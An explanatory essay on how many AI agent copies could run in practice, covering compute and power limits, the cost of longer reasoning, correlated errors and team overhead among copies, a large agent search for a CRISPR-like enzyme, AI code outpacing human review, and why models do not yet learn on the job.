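Companies have already begun to ration access, mostly in mild ways. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. OpenAI charges less for background jobs, which also encourages customers to wait. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that will soon be as good as today's best.

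Li and Bye see a risk of the opposite problem, that capacity will outgrow what customers will pay for. If only a fifth of the coming hardware served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, which would take it to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Revenue is a better guide to paying demand than token counts, which probably exaggerate demand because many of the new tokens come from small, cheap models. Fivefold revenue growth is close to the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity, so a severe shortage of copies in general looks less likely than recurring shortages of the best ones.

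### Power, memory and ordinary processors

Running 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would take about 31 gigawatts for the AI chips alone, at Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Serving all those agents would therefore take at least 28 such sites, costing around $1 trillion in total. A tenfold gain in throughput per watt would cut the power needed to about 3 gigawatts, but only once operators had replaced their older chips.

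For that reason the supply of new chips, which is growing quickly, may matter more than the supply of electricity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer chips are also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. The main constraint is still high-bandwidth memory, and agents make it tighter because their long histories fill memory that could otherwise serve more users. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving stored context to ordinary memory and disks. This frees space, but operators must then retrieve the data efficiently when the agent resumes.

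Agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools, compile their code and coordinate their steps. A data centre built for chatbots had one such processor for every four or eight AI chips. AMD says agents are pushing the ratio towards one to one (Quartz, 2026), and the company doubled its forecast for the server processor market in less than six months. If these processors are in short supply, some AI chips will sit idle while their agents wait for a program to run.

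## What longer reasoning costs in copies

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives much better answers at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but it writes about five times as many tokens, so the same chips finish roughly a fifth as many tasks. Most estimates of how many AI workers a training run could supply leave out this trade-off. If AI first matches top experts by reasoning at great length, there might at first be only thousands of such AI experts instead of millions.

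### Why more tokens help

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the problem is. If a proof takes more steps than the model can do in one pass, it has to write some of them down and continue from there. Once it has written that a triangle's missing side is 5, every later token can use that result. A model can also use extra tokens to solve a problem several times and compare the answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of long outputs but doesn't seem to increase the number of steps they can do in a single pass. Harder tasks therefore tend to need more tokens.

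The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra reasoning helps most on tasks whose solutions are easy to check, as in maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A user can use a thousand times the usual computation on a deep maths problem and nothing extra on finding a synonym. Developers can't target training compute like this, because a larger model needs more computation for every task. Ord has compared training to an employee's education, and inference to the time the employee gets to do the job.

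### One model at five settings

Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at each of its effort settings. The last column takes the number of tasks a fleet finishes at low effort as 100 and calculates how many it would finish with the same number of output tokens:

| Effort | Intelligence Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 100 |
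| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 57 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 40 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 32 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 19 |

Scores rise little above the high setting. Going from low to high takes two and a half times as many tokens and adds 12 points, while going from high to maximum more than doubles the tokens again and adds 2 points. Each extra million tokens adds 1.1 points between low and medium, but only 0.07 between high and maximum.

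The cost per task rises slightly less steeply than the token count, from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at maximum. This is probably because customers also pay for the text the model reads, which at maximum effort is about 31 tokens for each one it writes.

The last two points may still be worth the longer reasoning. The index averages over many tasks, and some of the extra successes could be on problems the model rarely solves at any lower setting.

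But maximum effort isn't always best. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scores 3 points higher on coding at extra high effort than at maximum. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) describes having GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 12 cents at high effort, 18 at extra high and 89 at maximum. Compared with the extra high version, the maximum version added layered feathers and a trailing red scarf.

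These settings cover only a fivefold range of tokens, so they don't show what a thousandfold increase would do. Ord noted in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. His updated report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

### Ord's argument: fewer copies or slower ones

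If a developer makes a model better by having it reason 100 times longer, its chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord adds that one could instead think of each copy as 100 times slower. Amodei's predicted speed of 10 to 100 times the human rate would then fall to 0.1 to 1 times the human rate. Either way, the chips do 1% as much work per day.

Training a better model reduces the number of copies far less than having the existing model reason for longer. Ord suggests a rule of thumb by which ten times as much reasoning improves a model about as much as five times as much training compute. A hundred times as much reasoning is then worth about 25 times as much training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer would use that compute to train a model five times larger, which needs five times as much compute per token. On a fixed set of inference chips, the developer could therefore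 run 80% fewer copies with the larger model, compared with 99% fewer if the original model reasoned for a hundred times as long. With longer reasoning, though, the developer doesn't have to pay for the larger training run.

Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, their owner couldn't immediately earn a profit and spend it on more chips, which is how Karnofsky expected the copies to multiply. Ord sees an advantage in the delay, because researchers could study these systems, and policymakers could watch demonstrations, before the systems had much effect on society.

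### Greenblatt's 20,000 experts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put a number on a similar argument in late 2024. He considered AI that is at least as good as top human experts at work such as research and development, and supposed that at first it would cost ten times as much as they do. His calculation was:

$15 million of compute an hour ÷ $300 an hour for an expert ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

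For $15 million, you could hire 50,000 human experts for an hour at $300 each, but only 5,000 AIs if each costs $3,000 an hour. The AIs can run around the clock, which is about four times as many hours as a person works, so 5,000 of them do the work of about 20,000 full-time experts. Greenblatt compared this with earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions, which are at least 500 times as high.

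He got the $15 million by taking OpenAI's 2024 compute spending of about $5 billion and tripling it every year for three years. The forecast looks good so far. It implies $45 billion for 2026, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic is spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

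With those figures, the same calculation gives:

| Compute spending | Per hour | AI costs ten times as much as a person | AI costs the same | AI costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's projection for about 2027 | $15 million | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $5.7 million | 7,600 | 76,000 | 760,000 |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $4.6 million | 6,000 | 61,000 | 610,000 |

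These numbers are all upper limits for the assumed cost, because they leave no compute for training, experiments or paying customers. If Anthropic gave its AI experts only 6% of its compute, as the leading company does in Dean's forecast, it could run fewer than 400 of them instead of 6,000. The assumed cost matters much more than the company's budget, because the budgets in the table differ by a factor of about three, while the cost of an AI expert relative to a human one could plausibly vary by a factor of a hundred or more.

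One objection to Greenblatt's calculation is that counting human-equivalents is misleading when an AI is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. He replied that an AI at least as good as top experts at everything could replace them anywhere, so the count is a lower bound.

### What skilled work costs in 2026

On the tasks they can do, current models cost far less than ten times as much as a human. GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 per task at maximum effort, which would pay for 75 seconds of an expert's time at $300 an hour. The model would cost ten times as much as the expert only if the expert finished the task in under eight seconds. Yet one of the tests in the index uses projects that span several weeks and involve thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a cost of $7.09 per task on its separate coding index, or 85 seconds of the expert's time.

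Astra also fails many of these tasks, and its owner pays for the failures and for finding them. If only one attempt in ten were good enough, a usable result would cost about $62, as much as 12 minutes of an expert's time, not including the cost of checking.

The cost also depends heavily on the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points while costing a twentieth as much. It also beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points, for under a third of what the older model cost.

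METR's measurements show AI agents completing ever longer tasks, but Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that these measurements leave out the cost of the work. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. If the cost per task grows ninefold, an hour's worth costs three times as much. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

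A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It calculates the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. That ratio hasn't risen from one frontier model to the next. Among tasks that models complete, the longer ones aren't more expensive relative to human cost either. Even when the analysis limits AI spending to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons double about every three months.

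This is fairly strong evidence that recent progress hasn't depended on increasingly expensive reasoning. At 1/32 of human cost, Anthropic's compute budget would pay for about 1.9 million human-equivalents instead of 6,000. But succeeding at a measured task half the time is a much lower bar than outperforming top experts, which was Greenblatt's bar. Developers might also choose to pay more to reach Greenblatt's bar sooner. According to the LessWrong analysis, extra spending on inference could lengthen time horizons beyond the current trend.

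Higher costs might be acceptable if the work is worth more. *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. That doubt seems justified for a difficult proof or a new drug, where a thousand cheap, half-finished attempts may be worth less than one expensive success.

### How long the best ability stays scarce

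Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage of AI experts to last. About a year and a half after OpenAI trained GPT-4, GPT-4o mini was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, which is a 20-fold fall in cost per year. He thought the number of AI experts could grow even faster than that, since spending would also rise and AI would speed up research. At 50-fold growth a year, 20,000 experts would become a million in a year. When another researcher asked how long the shortage would last, he said three months or less seemed plausible.

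AI experts that cost ten times as much as humans would reach the same cost in nine months if costs fell 20-fold a year, in eleven months at Epoch AI's average of 13-fold, and in about three years if costs only halved each year, as in Zhu's price index.

Costs have fallen faster in recent cases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol came within one point of it on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26. The index had cheaper tasks then, so these costs aren't comparable with the $6.24. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score of 57 on 17 November at about 15% of its cost per task. If an AI expert's cost fell that much, Anthropic's 6,000 human-equivalents would become about 41,000 in eleven weeks.

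A model can match another's average score and still do worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the coding index, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code. OpenAI released its cheap and expensive models within weeks of each other, so it may have developed them side by side. An eleven-week drop is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate.

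Distillation is one way to make such savings. A developer lets a model reason at length, then trains a new model to give the resulting answers directly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Its network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured. The retrained network played better without search, and better still with it, so they could repeat the process.

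Training is easier in Go because each game has a clear winner. In maths and programming, developers can likewise keep the solutions that pass a check and train on those. It is harder to know which of a model's long reflections on business strategy to train the next model on. Getting a model to write less, as OpenAI has done, also cuts costs.

Demand can keep the best models scarce even while costs fall. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that usage was growing faster than compute costs were falling, and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Developers also compete with their own customers for compute. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

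Which model is scarce also changes. Greenblatt argued that once expert-level AI is cheap, the money that used to buy it could buy a few copies of an AI substantially better than any expert. Public models already show a milder version of this. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol could match GPT-6 Astra's September score for about 94 cents a task, but the only OpenAI or Anthropic models that scored above 60 were GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which both cost four times as much per token as Sol.

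## What running many copies at once has been shown to add

More copies of a model produce more output, but they only sometimes achieve more than a single copy could. The work has to divide into parts, and good results have to be easy to tell from bad ones. Coordination also takes effort, and identical copies may all make the same mistake. Headcounts like Epoch AI's 7 million GPT-5 workers don't account for any of these limits.

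### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep a correct answer if one turns up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100 attempts. Another 100 attempts would double the compute and add about 0.6 percentage points.

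This calculation assumes a 5% chance on every problem. Suppose instead that the model solves a tenth of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. Its average on a single attempt is still 5%, but repetition now helps far less:

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved, if a tenth have a 50% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
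| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Success rates on real tasks can be just as uneven. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets, and over 20% of the designs worked. If the rate were 20% for every target, ten designs for one target would give an 89% chance of at least one success. But the rates ranged from 90% for the easiest targets to 0% for the hardest, where extra designs may not help.

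The formula also gives only the chance that a correct answer is somewhere in the pile. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then:

chance that an accepted answer is correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

For a model that is right 5% of the time, this gives:

| Wrong answers the checker lets through | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
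|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| All (no checker) | 5% |

If wrong answers outnumber right ones by twenty to one, a checker that accepts every right answer and one in twenty wrong ones will accept as many wrong answers as right ones. Making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion. Software that verifies mathematical proofs accepts almost no wrong answers, so huge numbers of attempts are worthwhile there. Someone who judges business plans by how convincing they sound may accept most of the bad ones.

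### Copies that make the same mistakes

Without a checker, the copies can vote. On a yes-or-no question, if each of 101 copies is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if each copy is right less than half the time. At 40% each, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Even models from different companies make strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference to the models' correlation.

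A standard formula shows how much this matters when you average the forecasts of n forecasters, all equally accurate, whose errors have correlation r:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth only 1.3. If the correlation is 0.2, a million forecasters are worth five independent ones.

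The comparison with people probably overstates the difference. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong in the same direction, though neither made a mistake. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used more predictable questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the evidence from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models tend to pick them.

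Copies of a single model share all their parameters, so their errors are probably at least as closely related as those of different models. The copies' answers still differ somewhat, because models usually choose each token partly at random and an operator can give each copy different instructions or sources. But a copy that checks another copy's work may well miss an error for the same reason the other copy made it.

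### Agents working as a team

Copies can also divide a task between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this works. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents never communicated. In the others, they debated, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. A team could take no more steps in total than the single agent it was compared with, so the experiment measured whether dividing the same computation helps.

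| Task | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% on average, and a team of agents with a coordinator scored 63%. The work divides naturally, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks at the news. The single agent had to explore these sources one after another and didn't get far enough into any of them.

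Teams of agents did badly at Minecraft planning because each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages used up steps that the single agent spent on the task.

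Using a team instead of a single agent added 58% overhead when the agents never communicated, 285% when they had a coordinator, and 515% when they had a coordinator and also discussed the work directly with each other. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent scored above 45%. This is only a rough rule, because the best type of team did slightly better on the office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%.

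These results come from conditions unfavorable to running many copies. When agents didn't communicate, the system joined their answers together without voting on them or checking them. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and all the models date from 2025. An operator with spare chips might also accept a lot of wasted computation to get an answer sooner.

A newer experiment also found that coordination overhead grows with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building software applications. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.) Tokens used per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing. The number of pairs that might need to communicate rises from 28 with eight agents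 to about 450,000 with 950. The eight-agent minimum applies to these particular tasks, and a larger team could still be worth the extra tokens if it finishes sooner or produces better software.

### A search by 950 agents

Large numbers of agents are most useful when they rarely need to communicate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A long run of repeated DNA next to the enzyme's gene resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

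*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

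The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes. They filed 19 reports for people to read, few enough for a small team to check properly. The discovery came from a side investigation, when one agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether known systems or published papers contained anything similar.

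The search took 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or about 2,800 tokens a second. At Claude Fable 5.2's speed of 103 tokens a second, one copy would take 24 days to write that much. Running many copies therefore saved roughly three weeks. The saving would be smaller if the token total includes text the agents read, and larger if they often had to wait for database searches. A single run also can't show whether 50 agents would have found the same thing.

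Anthropic's scientists did more of the later work themselves, carrying out the laboratory experiments and directing the follow-up analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active and don't know what the system does for the virus.

Researchers in Copenhagen disputed how new the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Times's account, *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known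 about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published any of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used their information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, though it acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

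If Anthropic is right, the agents needed about a day of searching to find a pattern that a specialist team had already noticed but not published. That would be an impressive result for speed and numbers, but weaker evidence of better thinking, since human experts had found the pattern too. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems".

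### More code than finished software

The best data on what happens when AI greatly increases output in ordinary work comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged into the product per engineer within a year.

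He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The new pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't come close to the target just by splitting up their work.

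Reviewing didn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, either because quality held up or because some faults had yet to appear. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

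In public projects, too, people check less of the work done with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of it. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

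A merged change is still some way from a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

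| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If a stage initially depends equally on both and human effort stays fixed, 2.8 times as much AI output would raise the stage's total output by 24%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. Extra copies would therefore add almost nothing until they could also take over the human work.

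More new apps have appeared in most of the large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. A larger share of them fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, in which case better models or more testing could help. Or people may need time to discover them, and more copies of a model writing code wouldn't speed that up.

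## Why copies do not learn on the job

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model for an eight-hour day. Together they work 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years at 2,000 hours a year. The next morning every copy starts again from the same parameters, without any of that experience unless somebody has written it down or trained the model on it. New employees would also know little on their second day, but after six months each would have about 1,000 hours of practice with the firm's customers, software and unwritten rules.

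Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. Estimates of how many human-equivalents could run don't account for the fact that copies lack this ability. They compare copies with people on a given task, but people get better at their tasks with experience.

### Learning that ends with the session

Models do learn within a session, through in-context learning. If you correct the first few paragraphs of a model's essay, the next ones are often closer to what you want. The corrections affect what the model writes because they are part of the text it processes for every new token. They don't change its weights, so their effect is lost when the session ends. For this reason, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) doesn't count reasoning over a temporary context as continual learning.

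One option is to keep a copy's work in a single session that never ends. A context of a million tokens holds about four days of work at Epoch AI's human rate of 240,000 tokens per working day. Six months of work would be 30 million tokens. Kimi K2.6 would need about 1,000 GB per copy to store the intermediate results for that much text, twice the size of the model's weights. A long context can therefore substitute for a few days of experience, but a longer job requires choosing what to keep.

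### Patel's argument

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models' inability to learn on the job is the main reason companies haven't replaced more of their staff with them. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his show. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

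Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has to play from the notes alone. No student would learn that way, however good the notes were. He predicted that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

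In a follow-up that December, Patel pointed out that developers pay for training environments where models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close (*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 2025). This argument seems too simple, because even if copies could learn Excel at work, it might be cheaper to train the skill once and give it to all of them. But general training can't teach a model what a particular client dislikes.

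Ryan Greenblatt, who made the estimate of 20,000 AI experts, replied that people probably learn at work through something like reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AIs are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree and both are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) plus a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems.

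Greenblatt also argued that something other than the inability to learn on the job limited AI at most useful tasks. At the time, agents couldn't match a programmer given three hours. They have since become much better at long programming tasks, so that inability probably accounts for more of what still holds them back.

One of the AI 2027 scenario's authors, replying to the same essay, gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that this and other advances would come sooner.

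### Why developers leave the weights alone

One reason is that giving each copy its own weights is expensive. If 10,000 copies of Kimi each changed their own weights, they would need 5 million GB of storage, and the chips could no longer read one set of weights for a whole batch of users. Developers can avoid most of this expense with LoRA, which freezes the main weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Many customers can then share the main model, each with their own extra weights.

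A harder problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new can damage what the model already knows. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested it on the first nineteen. The model got 1% of the questions right when the training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

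In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. How well it remembered the first fact depended mainly on how it learned the later ones. It got about 46% of questions on the first fact right when the later training was varied and about 8% when it was repetitive, regardless of how it had learned that fact. A larger model might forget less, but a new job requires learning far more than twenty facts.

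Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, which makes each update more expensive. They also have to balance plasticity and stability, so that the model changes enough to learn new skills but not so much that it loses old ones. Some updates go badly wrong. O'Neill and colleagues compared sixteen training set-ups and had to exclude one because it made the model produce repetitive text.

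Feedback from real work is also noisy. If a user rewrites a paragraph, the model may have written it badly, or the user may have changed their mind. A customer who stops replying could be satisfied or fed up. Feedback is clearer when a program can check the answer.

Privacy is another obstacle, since a model trained on one company's documents might reveal them to another. Removing the information afterwards is difficult, because the weights can still hold traces of a fact that seems to be gone. O'Neill and colleagues studied facts that a model could no longer answer any questions about. Learning such a fact had made the model more likely to produce a sentence stating it, and typically 69% of that increase remained.

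Frequent updates also complicate safety testing. Developers test one set of weights before release, and the results may not apply once the weights change. If every customer's copies learned separately, a developer would have thousands of slightly different models to test.

### Writing lessons down

The most common workaround is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model written notes. After a task, the agent records what worked, what failed and any corrections it received. Before the next task, software searches the notes for relevant entries and puts them in the context. This closely resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, except that much office work is easier to describe in words than playing an instrument.

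In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen Mistral Large model with this kind of memory succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as the same model with a fixed set of documents to search. The notes came from feedback that agents get in ordinary work, such as whether a task succeeded and what someone later corrected. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

Anthropic already sells this kind of memory. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from, and lets customers restore an earlier version or delete entries. The Japanese company Rakuten, a customer, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Anthropic published that figure in its own product announcement, and it probably comes from work where the same mistakes recur.

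A second feature, dreaming, tidies the notes between sessions. It reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries and keeps the old one, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that this can reveal patterns no single agent would see, such as a mistake that many agents make. Customers can check the changes before they take effect.

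Notes can leave out what matters, though. Patel found that Claude Code often undid improvements they had worked out together because its session summary left out the reasons for them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a changed memory is evidence of learning only if later work improves.

### Whether agents improve with practice

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured that improvement directly. They ran each system on a series of related tasks twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh each time, and calculated:

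gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 20 of a possible 80 points. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names and prices in different formats. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

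The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context and no special memory software, gained 25.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, gained only 19.5% with the same set-up, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

Dedicated memory software had little advantage over plain history. With GPT-5.4, plain history and a popular memory tool called Mem0 both gained about 20%, while a notepad the model kept for itself gained 8%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 9% and cost more than three times as much as plain history. However, these series had at most 90 tasks. Plain history would do worse in a job lasting months, because it would no longer fit in the context.

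A newer benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), resembles office work more closely. It consists of 120 projects with five linked assignments each. In one project, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a fault, adapts a fix, checks security and writes a notice for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and its weights stay frozen throughout.

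Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of the assignments when it had feedback and a second try. It passed the first assignment in 86% of projects. Among the projects still going, its pass rates on the next four assignments were 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, with no steady improvement. It may still have learned, because later assignments have more requirements. A fair test would compare it with the same agent with its memory erased before each project. The benchmark's creators suggest this comparison but haven't reported one.

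The software around the model also made a large difference. Six models completed an average of 28% of assignments in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 17% in another, OpenClaw. Better software might therefore improve current models' performance considerably without changing their weights.

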